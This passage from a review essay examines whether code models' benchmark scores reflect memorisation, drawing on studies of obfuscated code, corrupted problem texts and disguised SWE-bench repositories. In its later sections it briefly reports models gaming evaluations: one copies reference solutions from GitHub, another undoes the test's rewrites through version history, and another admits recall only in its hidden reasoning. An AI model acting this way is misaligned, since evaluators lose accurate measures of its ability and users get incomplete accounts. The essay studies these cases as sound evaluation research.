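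The paper also reports that general-purpose models described code better than models specialised in code. This comparison is lopsided, because GPT-4o is almost certainly much larger than any of the code models. Some code models also had problems that had little to do with reading code. For example, between 55% and 78% of StarChat's descriptions weren't about programming. One of the steadiest small models appears in the results as "QwenCoder", but the only Qwen model in the paper's list is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, so it isn't clear whether "QwenCoder" is a code model.

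The code models generally restored obfuscated programs better than the general-purpose models did, except for the two GPT models. Nikiema and colleagues checked each restored program by compiling it and running tests. The best models passed about 90% of the time on renamed code, but a model could pass by copying the obfuscated program unchanged, since it already works. The researchers then had GPT-4o describe the working restorations and compared these descriptions with descriptions of the originals. Average success on this stricter check was 22.7% for renamed code and 12.7% for encrypted literals.

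For 13 of the programs, no model accurately described any version, including the original. These programs were shorter than average (406 tokens, compared with 664), so dense code may be hard for these models regardless of obfuscation. The study provides little evidence about memory, because CodeNet has been public since 2021 and there were no newer problems for comparison.

### Seven models translating protected code

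Translation is easier to score than description, because researchers can run the translated program. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues had seven models translate working solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python functions.

The researchers obfuscated the source programs in five ways. Two renamed the identifiers, one in sequence (`v0`, `v1`) and the other at random. A third added branches that never run, and a fourth removed comments and spacing. The fifth, CodeCipher, learns changes designed to confuse language models in particular. In a separate condition, each model first tried to restore the obfuscated program to readable code and then translated the result.

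| Model | Original code | Obfuscated | Restored first | Rescue rate | Degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 69.8% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% | 64.0% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 60.7% | 55.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% | 58.3% | 27.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% | 32.2% | 33.5% |
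| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | 56.5% | 53.7% | 32.6% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 95.2% |

The first three columns are Pass@1 scores. GPT-4.1 lost 2.9 points on obfuscated code. Qwen3-Coder gained 2.2, although the paper's text reports a drop of about 3. On average across the models, obfuscation lowered scores by between 2.5 and 4.3 points for C++, Go and JavaScript, and raised them by 2.9 points for Java.

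These obfuscations are mild on the whole. Removing comments and whitespace leaves every name and step in place, and none of the five methods flattened the control flow.

DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B gained 13.3 points, which is too much to attribute to meaningless names being helpful. The study capped output at 2,500 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily use up before it reaches an answer. Unfinished answers may therefore partly explain DeepSeek's low score on the original code, but they don't explain why it would finish more often on obfuscated code.

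Output format probably also lowered the score of CodeLlama-70B, which did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter version. Wen and colleagues found that the larger model often gave several alternative solutions with explanations, whereas the smaller model gave a single short function. They note that their scoring may penalise answers with several solutions even when a later one is correct.

### Why restoring the code first often hurts

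If obfuscation hides useful information, cleaning up the code before translating it sounds sensible. It lowered the score for six of the seven models.

Wen and colleagues use two rates to explain this. The *rescue rate* is the share of tasks that a model solved after restoring the code, among those it solved with the original code but failed with the obfuscated version. The *degradation rate* is the share that it failed after restoring the code, among those it solved with both versions.

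Suppose a model translates 100 original programs correctly and obfuscation makes it fail on five of them. If restoration fixes three of the five, the rescue rate is 60%. If restoration also breaks eight of the other 95, the degradation rate is about 8%. The rescue rate is much higher, but restoration has reduced the number of correct translations from 95 to 90.

Restoring the code lowered GPT-4.1's score from 90.0% to 86.8%. The paper nevertheless concludes that the rescues substantially outweigh the damage, because it subtracts the model's degradation rate from its rescue rate and gets +61.4 points. This subtraction is misleading because the two rates are percentages of groups of very different sizes.

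Restoring the original names can help when they carry information the model needs. In one case, the variables `low`, `high` and `mid` in a Java binary search program were renamed `a`, `b` and `c`, and GPT-4.1 got the loop condition wrong when translating the program. After restoring the names, it translated it correctly.

But restoration can break a program that was still correct after obfuscation. While cleaning up a Java function that sums an array, a model changed the end of the loop from `arr.length` to `arr.length - 1`. The same mistake in the `total_price` function would skip the last price and return 7 instead of 12 for [3, 4, 5], so even a perfect translation of the restored function would fail. In another case, restoration turned a short JavaScript expression into a loop three times as long.

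Each model in this study had to restore the code as well as read it, so a model that read code poorly was also likely to restore it poorly. A better restoration tool might have helped the weaker models more.

Recovering the original names is difficult even for newer models. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, asked three models to restore class, method and field names in 51 recent Java projects. At best, the models recovered 16.42% of the names exactly. Exact matching understates how useful the restored code was, since one model suggested `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`. Still, the low score suggests that the models weren't simply recognising these projects and filling in remembered names.

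### Do stronger models lose less?

Wen and colleagues call model capability the primary factor in their results. That description fits code restoration well, since models that scored higher on the original programs had much lower degradation rates (ρ = −0.89, calculated from the published figures).

Across the seven models, the original score had almost no relationship with the number of points kept on obfuscated code (ρ = −0.14). Qwen2.5-Coder had the fourth-highest original score and lost the most points. CodeLlama-70B lost only 1.6 points, but its original score was low.

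A high score can also make a model look more robust than it is. GPT-4.1 kept 97% of its original score and CodeLlama-7B kept 86%, but their odds of success (passes per failure) fell by similar proportions. GPT-4.1's odds fell from about 13 to 9, or 31%, and CodeLlama-7B's fell from 1.33 to 0.96, or 28%. By this measure, obfuscation made translation harder for both models to about the same degree. GPT-4.1 lost fewer points because most of the tasks were well within its ability, so it could still pass them when they became somewhat harder. Memorisation isn't needed to explain this effect, which is probably part of the reason strong models look so stable on easy benchmarks.

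A high score doesn't guarantee stability, though. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tested models that judge whether two programs do the same thing. On one dataset, CodeBERT's F1 score, which penalises both missed matches and false alarms, fell from 94.06% to 19.89% after a combination of rewrites. The same changes could also affect detectors with similar original scores very differently. These detectors are specialised classifiers and don't write code, but *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) similarly found no robustness ranking for coding agents that held across different agent software.

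### Recognising HumanEval behind the disguise

In the protected-code study, models could recognise these public problems in several ways. HumanEval was originally a Python benchmark, and the models had to translate into Python, so a model that remembered a published solution would already have it in the target language.

The tests also call each function by a fixed name, and the prompt required the models to use that name. If it was something like `has_close_elements`, from HumanEval's first problem, it would be a strong clue even when every name in the source program was meaningless.

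The source programs may also include the original problem statement. If the obfuscation left that text unchanged, a model could write the Python function from the description while barely relying on the code.

This doesn't prove that the models relied on memory, because a model can also translate a program line by line without recognising the problem or understanding what the program is for. For example, the central step in the renamed version of `total_price` is `var2 += var3`, which looks almost the same in Java and Python. A model can translate that line without knowing that the function adds up prices. Keeping a score in translation may therefore require less understanding than it seems to.

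Output prediction doesn't allow this shortcut. In *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, obfuscation consistently lowered output-prediction scores on Java programs from two benchmarks, HumanEval and CruxEval. The contrast with translation is only suggestive, because this study used different models and added harsher changes, including control-flow flattening.

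Programs that nobody has seen before can cause larger drops. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) asked models to predict the number that a program returns when it finishes. People wrote some of the programs, and a fuzzer, a tool that generates random test programs, produced the others. Models that averaged at least 45% on the human-written programs lost between 13 and 40 points on the random ones, with a median loss of 24. Neither memory of public code nor ordinary coding conventions can help much with a random program, and the random programs may also have been harder to follow.

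### Solving problems that nobody can read

Recognition is easier to detect when the task no longer contains enough information to be solved. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues at the University of Cambridge corrupted the problem descriptions instead of the code. They added typing errors, deleted words or cut off the end of the text, each at ten levels of severity from 0.1 to 1.0.

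They used the first 20 problems in a LeetCode dataset, which date from around 2015, and 20 from March 2025. The 2025 problems came out after all five models they tested had been released: Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini.

| | Old problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average solved with the original text | 61% | 33% |
| Relative drop at level 0.3 | 5% | 49% |
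| Level at which the score halved | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Solved above level 0.7 | 122 of 900 attempts | 0 of 900 attempts |

Four researchers with strong coding skills looked at random examples and estimated how many they could understand. None of them expected to solve any coding problem above level 0.5. This baseline is rough because they didn't try to write solutions.

One truncated problem read only "Given a signed 32-bit integ", and all five models solved it. The full problem asks for the digits of a number in reverse order. The models could not have worked that out from the truncated text, so they must have recognised the opening. Sendyka and colleagues call this behaviour *eager pattern matching*, in which a model responds to a few familiar features by solving a problem it knows from training, whether or not that is the problem in the prompt.

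The new problems were harder even before they were corrupted, which accounts for some of the gap. But the models solved none of the 900 heavily corrupted new problems, when they would have solved about 65 if they had kept the same share of their original score on both sets. The new problems may also depend more on small details that corruption destroys, and 20 problems per set is a small sample. Even so, this is strong evidence that models recognise well-known problems from fragments.

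It is weaker evidence of verbatim recall. A model that recognises the digit-reversal problem may reproduce a stored solution, or it may remember only the question and write a new solution, which is easy once the task is known. In both cases, the model uses remembered information that was not in the prompt.

The researchers also wrote problems that looked like famous ones but asked for something else. A well-known LeetCode problem asks for the median, or middle value, of two sorted arrays combined. Their version asked for the median of each array and didn't say that the arrays were sorted. All five models answered the original question instead.

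Another problem described two sorted arrays joined end to end and asked which was longer. All the models solved it when the text was clean. After the text was corrupted, three treated it as the median problem, two wrote unrelated code, and none answered the actual question. The models tended to fall back on a problem they knew when the text became unclear, so skill at repairing damaged text doesn't fully explain their results.

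### What a kept score can mean

The Cambridge results show that a model can recognise a problem even when its text is badly corrupted, so recognition is a realistic explanation for some of the kept scores. They don't show that GPT-4.1 remembered the HumanEval solutions. Solving an unreadable description is suspicious because the corruption has destroyed information, and nobody could do it from the prompt alone. Obfuscated code keeps all the information needed to work out its behaviour, so a competent programmer could translate it with enough patience.

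Sendyka and colleagues suggest using a slow decline as a sign that a model trained on a benchmark. Djiré and colleagues instead treat a sudden drop after a small change as the sign of memorisation. To illustrate this, they asked GPT-4o to complete a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text. As they corrupted the texts, its performance fell abruptly on the poem but gradually on the BBC text.

Memory could explain both why some scores fall suddenly and why others stay high long after the text has become unreadable. The result depends on whether the change removes the cue that triggers the memory. A model may need the exact preceding words to complete a poem word for word, while a distinctive phrase may be enough for it to identify a programming problem.

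Djiré and colleagues list some of the training data for StarCoder, one of the models they tested, and it includes both APPS and CodeContests, two collections of programming problems. On APPS, StarCoder's score was unusually sensitive to rewording of the problem (about 0.8), as their theory predicts. But they describe APPS as an exception among StarCoder's results and report no similar spike on CodeContests, so a model can apparently train on a benchmark without showing the expected sudden drop.

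A model that keeps its score after obfuscation didn't depend on the cue that changed. If GPT-4.1 translates a program just as well with meaningless variable names, it didn't need the original names for that task. But it could still have used the function's required name, the problem description or the constants to recognise the problem. Ruling that out would require the model to score just as well on equally difficult problems it couldn't have seen.

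A model's answers may not show whether it remembered something. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) had five models fill in missing code in existing software projects, and used two judges to check whether the models said they remembered the original code. Only GLM 5.3's reasoning was readable. It said in its reasoning that it remembered the code for 64% of samples, but never said so in its messages to the user. The other four models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, mentioned recall in at most 1% of their messages. Given GLM's results, this is weak evidence that they didn't remember the code. The experiment didn't test obfuscation, and a model can claim to remember code that it is reconstructing. But if models behave the same way on obfuscated benchmarks, they could recognise the original program without saying so in their answers.

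## Coding agents in renamed and rewritten repositories

A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it run commands, search and edit files, and run tests. To fix a bug in a large project, it first has to find the right file. A model that knows the project from training may go almost straight to it. Changing the project's names should remove that advantage. Several groups tested agents on altered repositories in 2026.

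### SWE-bench Verified and why OpenAI dropped it

Most of these experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and the repository as it stood before the developers resolved it. It has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests check whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking anything else.

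OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the larger SWE-bench benchmark and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. It became a standard measure of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set.

One reason was that many tests were still unfair. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a new function, `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

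The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, a framework for building websites, had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, with up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced wording from the issue and the developers' exact change, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks were affected. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

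### How much the models already knew

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure what models remembered before they saw any code. Experts split each issue into pieces, from broad to specific. The model first saw only the task's ID and a few pieces, without the repository, the developers' patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether the model's answer contained correct details that were not in the prompt and decided whether to reveal more.

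They sorted the results into four groups by what the model recalled: nothing specific, the affected files or symbols, the logic of the repair, or actual content from the patch or tests. For every model they tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and in more than 18% the model recalled content from the patch or tests.

The 65% figure may overstate how much the models remembered, because a good guess can look like recall. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only an issue's text and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, and still 53% on 245 issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas.

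Models probably know the layout of those projects too, and many file names are easy to guess from a bug's description. The gap between 76% and 53% suggests that models know more about the benchmark's tasks or its 12 projects, but the 53% shows that naming the right file is weak evidence that a model has seen a particular fix. Recalling the content of a patch is stronger evidence, though some one-line fixes are also easy to guess. Running the same recall test on issues written after a model's release would show how often experts mistake a guess for a memory.

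### Four ways to disguise a repository

Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a program that gives the agent a disguised version of a repository, with a different disguise for each random seed. It has four levels, which the researchers can use separately or together.

At *Level 1*, one language model rewords and reorders the issue's text and drops details the task doesn't need. Another checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.

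*Level 2* changes names and file paths. The program collects the project's own names, excluding those from Python and outside libraries. It splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. Django's `QuerySet`, which represents the results of a database query, becomes `LedgerSuite`, because `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`. `Ledger` can then replace `Query` in other names too.

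The renaming doesn't change the real files at this level, because a translator sits between the agent and the repository. If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the translator searches the real code for `QuerySet` and returns the results with the invented names. It also restores the real names in the agent's edits.

This avoids two problems with ordinary renaming scripts. A missed name can't stop the original code from compiling or running, although a badly translated edit still could. The translator also processes the issue text, so a class has the same name in the issue and in the code.

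*Level 3* changes the order of neighbouring functions and classes within a file, and of methods within a class. Some orders would break the code. For example, Python has to load a class before any other class that builds on it. The obfuscation tool maps these dependencies and picks a random order that satisfies them.

*Level 4* rewrites the code near the place where the fix belongs, so that it does the same thing in a different way. The loop-free version of the leap-year function is a small example. A separate agent rewrites the code and is instructed to leave the bug in place.

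Levels 3 and 4 do change the real files, but only those the developers' patch touched, because transforming every file would have cost too much.

For these two levels, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests on each altered repository. They kept it only if every test that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Otherwise, a rewrite could accidentally fix the bug, and the agent would succeed without fixing anything. These checks can't prove that the bug is the same, because a test can also fail for a new reason, so reviewers compared 100 random tasks at each level with the originals. They confirmed that both versions described the same problem and gave equivalent information.

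### Most of the loss comes from names

All the models ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple agent program that works through a command line. The scores for the disguised repositories are averages over three disguises per task:

| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Level 1: issue text | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Level 2: names and paths | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
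| Level 3: order of definitions | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Level 4: local rewriting | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four levels | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

With all four levels on, GPT-5.1 lost 8.4 points (a relative drop of 19%), GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 (24%) and DeepSeek lost 6.0 (8%).

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, was tested only with full obfuscation, on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Its score fell 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, a relative drop of 25%. This was the largest drop in points, but the relative drop was only slightly larger than GPT-5.4-mini's across all 500 tasks. Without Gemini's results on the other 200 tasks, it is unclear whether leakage caused the larger drop.

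Changing only the names accounts for 7.4 of the 8.4 points GPT-5.1 lost and for all of DeepSeek's loss. It accounts for 6.4 of the 11.2 points GPT-5.4-mini lost, and the changes to order and local code also lowered that model's score noticeably.

Rewording the issue had no effect on either GPT model's score. The models may still have memorised the issues, since a reworded description can still trigger recall of a bug from the training data.

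The small effects of Levels 3 and 4 are also hard to interpret, because these levels changed only a few files. The rest of the repository was unchanged, so an agent could still use familiar names to navigate it.

Some of the drop may come from the experiment's setup. GPT-5.1's starting score of 44.6% is surprisingly low, since *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.0% for the older GPT-5 with the same agent program. Settings such as how much each model reasoned before acting may explain the difference. A model that reasons little may depend more on its first guess about where to look, and so be more sensitive to names.

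DeepSeek may also have failed some tasks because it ran out of actions. The full disguise raised its average from 46 to 100 per task, and some of its longest runs probably hit the limit of 250. Those runs might have succeeded with a higher limit.

Tests that require a particular new name could cause another problem. In the Pylint task, a solver might guess `get_annotation` because the project already has a function called `get_visibility`. If that function appeared as `fetch_exposure` in the disguised code, a sensible solver might choose `fetch_annotation` instead. The translator converts back only names it has already used in that session, so the hidden tests would probably fail. This is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because OpenAI's audit found about 49 tasks with tests this strict, and they came from a group of tasks that o3 often failed anyway.

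### More searching, sometimes for the same patch

With all four levels of obfuscation applied to the repositories, the average number of actions agents took per task rose by 62% for GPT-5.1, 76% for GPT-5.4-mini, 81% for Gemini and 116% for DeepSeek.

Chen and colleagues sorted the extra actions of two models into types. Moving around the repository, searching, reading files and running small experiments made up 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions and 83.6% of DeepSeek's. Editing and testing made up the rest. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched, while DeepSeek more often ran bits of code to see what they did. Agents also explore a lot in ordinary repositories, so these shares would be more informative if compared with the shares for the original tasks. Still, we would expect this behaviour from an agent that no longer knew where things were in the repository.

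One Django task is an example of the extra work. Django automatically gives certain classes a method named `get_FOO_display()`, where `FOO` is the name of a field. The reported bug is that Django overwrites this method even when a programmer has written their own version.

In the original repository, the agent listed the files and then searched for `get_.*_display` inside `django/db/models/`. The search led to the faulty code, which installs the method without checking whether one already exists. The agent added the check and finished in 37 actions.

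In the disguised repository, the faulty file was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`, and the method's name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. The agent listed the Python files, looked through the top-level folders, and searched the source code and tests. After finding the right code, it still read related files and built a small example that reproduced the bug. It took 217 actions and submitted the same patch.

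The obfuscation clearly made the agent take more actions on this task. It is less clear that the agent had relied on memory of the fix when it worked on the original version. It could have narrowed the search just by knowing that Django keeps its database code in `django/db/models/`, which many Django programmers know. The case is also extreme, since the number of actions rose almost sixfold.

### Names that could mislead a newcomer

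A programmer who has never used Django could still make a reasonable guess about `QuerySet`, but its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, sounds like part of an accounting program. Renaming therefore removes accurate information and sometimes adds false information, which could slow down even an agent with no memory of Django. The experiment by Shen and colleagues showed that models often rely on false names even when the code contradicts them.

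Some of SchrodingerRepo's names are less misleading. In the Django task, `storage_engine` is a fair substitute for `db`, and `entries` is fairly close to `fields`. Chen and colleagues wanted plausible names that would keep the code looking natural. But because some of the names mislead, it is hard to know how much of the 6.0 to 7.4 points lost at Level 2 came from lost familiarity and how much from misleading names.

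Replacing every name with a close synonym would help to test whether scores fall because the new names give false information. If `QuerySet` became something like `LookupCollection` and scores fell just as far, that would be a poor explanation for the drop.

### A test on 110 newer tasks

Another check is to obfuscate repositories for tasks the model can't have seen. If the invented names make the work harder for everyone, they should lower performance on these tasks too.

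Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps collecting new issues. All of them date from after the model's release. Here are the results beside those for SWE-bench Verified, with all four levels on:

| GPT-5.4-mini, original → disguised | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | Newer tasks (110) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.8% → 35.6% | 17.27% → 17.27% |
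| Actions per task | 11.25 → 19.83 (+76%) | 15.82 → 17.11 (+8%) |
| Input tokens per task | 65,905 → 234,216 (+255%) | 143,626 → 175,232 (+22%) |
| Output tokens per task | 1,564 → 2,915 (+86%) | 2,843 → 3,286 (+16%) |

The model's score on the newer tasks didn't change. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

The sample is too small to support such a firm conclusion. A score of 17.27% means the model solved 19 of the 110 tasks. If it had lost 11.2 points, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only about seven, so the result makes an equal point drop unlikely. But if it had lost the same share of its successes, 24%, it would have solved 14 or 15. Agents often pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, so a few lucky passes could hide a loss of four or five tasks.

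The token counts are better evidence. Input tokens measure how much text the model read, including its own earlier steps, and the average covers every task, even the ones it failed. Input tokens rose by 255% on the exposed tasks and by 22% on the newer ones. The starting levels differed, but the absolute increase was also much larger on the exposed tasks, at about 168,000 tokens per task compared with 32,000.

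If the invented names were simply hard to work with, the newer tasks should also have become much more expensive. The 22% increase may be roughly what the obfuscation adds for a solver who doesn't know the project. Most of the remaining increase on SWE-bench Verified would then come from losing familiar cues.

But the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. The newer tasks were far harder for this model even without obfuscation, and an agent may give up on a task it can't solve after the same number of steps whatever the names look like. The repositories may also differ in size, and odd names probably add more steps in a large project because there are more places to search. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison with only one model, so it isn't known whether DeepSeek or Gemini would show the same contrast.

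Even without the disguise, the newer tasks took more than twice as many input tokens as the SWE-bench Verified tasks, which would make sense if GPT-5.4-mini normally needs fewer tokens in familiar projects. But the disguised SWE-bench tasks took more tokens than the disguised newer ones, and lost familiarity alone wouldn't account for that. Larger repositories could explain the difference, or the model may have partly recognised Django and kept searching for things that had been renamed.

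Chen and colleagues also found that, among the newer tasks, costs rose more in widely used, long-standing repositories. The model could not have memorised fixes for these issues, which didn't exist when it was trained, but it could have known the projects well. If project size isn't the cause, this result points to familiarity with a codebase rather than verbatim recall of patches.

A smaller experiment with questions instead of bugs also fits that reading. Chen and colleagues asked two models 144 questions about three other projects (Conan, Reflex and Streamlink). GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 with the full disguise, and changing names alone caused 3.95 of those 4.64 points. DeepSeek's score barely moved, from 72.97 to 72.42, but it took 43% more actions. These tasks have no patch to remember, so scores can drop even without one. However, names also help models answer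 questions about code, and the experiment had no newer projects for comparison.

### Harder disguises and stronger agents

No independent group appears to have repeated the SchrodingerRepo experiment. Two related studies tested stronger agents on altered repositories, but they changed different things.

Li and colleagues tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified after changing the code in three ways that preserved its behaviour. They replaced direct imports (lines that load code from another file) with chains of imports through four extra files. They renamed the file that needed fixing and put similar-looking fakes nearby. They moved constants from the code into separate data files.

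The average score fell 17 points, from 66.8% to 49.78%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 75.2% to 63.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 70.6% to 54.4%. These drops are larger than most of those in SchrodingerRepo, but they are weak evidence about familiarity because the changes would slow a person down too. Anyone would need longer to follow an import through four extra files or tell a real file from a fake, and the models had to open an average of 13 files per task instead of about five.

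Li and colleagues added the difficulty deliberately, to make the agents gather more context. In a follow-up task, the agent had to restore a missing link in one of the import chains. GPT-5 succeeded 11% of the time, but 82% of the time when given a short explanation of how the researchers had altered the repository. Its main problem was evidently working out the artificial structure.

The changes in *A Jagged Frontier* were much milder. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues used 14 kinds of rewrite, such as swapping the branches of an `if` statement or adding code that never runs. They replaced the names of local variables with synonyms but kept all other existing names, including those of files, classes and functions. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models in two agent programs on 54 tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI now recommends.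 Each agent attempted every task 20 times in its original form and once in each of 20 altered versions, so lucky runs affect the results less than in most studies.

Scores fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, but the drop was statistically significant in only six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. Most of the names an agent uses to navigate a repository stayed the same, so the generally small drops fit Chen and colleagues' finding that names matter more than local code.

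These results also allow a rough test of the memory explanation. OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was much rarer, and no model reproduced a complete patch. If memory caused the drops, they should be larger on SWE-bench Verified. They were in fact smaller:

| Average over four models | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Point drop, mini-SWE-agent | 1.34 | 1.88 |
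| Point drop, OpenCode | 1.88 | 3.65 |

Costs moved in the direction the memory explanation predicts. Among successful runs, they rose by 4% to 23% in all eight combinations on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, again among successful runs, they rose by 9% to 13% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE-agent. The two task sets come from different projects, and nobody matched them for difficulty, so neither pattern settles the question.

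Some of the drops had nothing to do with memory. A few rewrites added unused strings containing keywords from the issue. In a task from the Open Library project, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for one of these keywords, and the added strings misled it. Agents could also undo the rewrites. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 found from the project's version history that the latest commit had added the odd code, and restored the earlier version before submitting its patch. SchrodingerRepo's name changes are safer from this because the invented names exist only in the translator.

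Agents with internet access can also look up answers they haven't worked out. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. Invented names would make such searches harder, so if agents have internet access during an experiment, a drop in scores could come from failed searches rather than failed recall. The 237 tasks also show that a model may be able to solve a problem even when it copies the answer. The same could be true of many tasks in Chen and colleagues' recall test. The models showed signs of remembering more than 65% of them, yet disguising the tasks lowered scores by only 6 to 14 points.

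Scores may reveal little about how obfuscation affects the newest agents, because these agents are so strong. After engineers repaired or removed two-thirds of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. As with GPT-4.1's translations of HumanEval, scores this high can barely change even when the tasks get harder, so the number of tokens an agent uses would probably be more informative.

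## Training and steering models to rely less on surface cues

The experiments so far changed the code and measured how far scores fell. Another approach is to keep the obfuscated code, change the model, and see whether the score recovers. If it does, and the change gave the model no new knowledge about the tasks, then the model could probably do the reasoning all along but was hindered by missing or misleading surface cues.

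A training or steering method reduces a model's reliance on surface cues only if it helps more on obfuscated code than on ordinary code. Otherwise, it has just made the model better in general. A model trained on obfuscated code may also just become familiar with the transformations it saw, in which case the gain should shrink on new ones.

### A formula or a step-by-step trace

*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* opens with a short Java program that prints C(3, 2), the number of ways to choose two items from three. The program computes this in a method named `binomialCoefficient`. When asked to explain the program and predict its output, a model described the loop but based its answer of 3 on the mathematical value of C(3, 2).

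The researchers then renamed the method, added code that does nothing, and inserted conditions that look complicated but always come out the same way. Without those additions, and translated into Python, the disguised method is roughly:

```python
def m_00lI1(n, k):
    res = 1
    k = min(k, n - k)
    for i in range(k):
        res = res * (n - i) // (i + 1)
    return res
```

This time the model traced the program. It evaluated each added condition and changed k from 2 to 1 because k was larger than n − k (1). It then stepped through the loop once, which took `res` from 1 to 3, and again answered 3.

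Both answers were correct, so the obfuscation changed the model's method but not the result. Using the formula isn't verbatim recall, since anyone who knows some combinatorics could do the same. The shortcut fails only when the code doesn't do what its name suggests. If a bug initialised `res` to 2, the program would print 6, but the formula would still give 3. The paper names both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4 as the source of the first answer, so the two explanations may not come from the same model.

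Such shortcuts seem to be rare. The researchers labelled a sample of Qwen2.5-7B's explanations for questions it consistently answered correctly. On original code, only 6.3% of explanations relied on a surface cue, while 74.2% worked through the execution step by step. Surface shortcuts were slightly more common on obfuscated code, at 10.7%. Written explanations are imperfect evidence, but these figures give little reason to treat the binomial example as typical.

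### Moving attention to the lines that matter

The proposed remedy, CodeSteer, changes how the model distributes its attention. When a language model produces a new token, components called attention heads set how much weight each earlier token gets, and each head's weights add up to 1.

CodeSteer first uses Joern, a program-analysis tool, to map how values and conditions affect each other in the program. It keeps the parts that both depend on the input and influence the output, along with the conditions that control them. In the disguised binomial program, it keeps the loop and the updates to `res` and drops an added counter that never affects the result. CodeSteer then gives each token k in the prompt a relevance value p(k), which is higher for tokens in the parts it kept.

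While the model writes its answer, CodeSteer adjusts the attention A(k) that a head gives to each token:

new A(k) = A(k) · (p(k) + ε)^β / Σⱼ A(j) · (p(j) + ε)^β

Here β sets the strength of the steering, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents numerical problems. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a useless line and 40% to a relevant one, with relevance values of 0.1 and 0.4. With β = 1 and ε ignored, multiplying attention by relevance gives 0.06 and 0.16. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the useless line gets 27% of the attention and the relevant line 73%.

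CodeSteer steers only about a quarter of the attention heads in a group of late layers, choosing those that already attend most to the relevant tokens. As the answer grows, CodeSteer also treats recent tokens as somewhat relevant, so that the model can keep track of its own working. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and keeps the whole program in the prompt.

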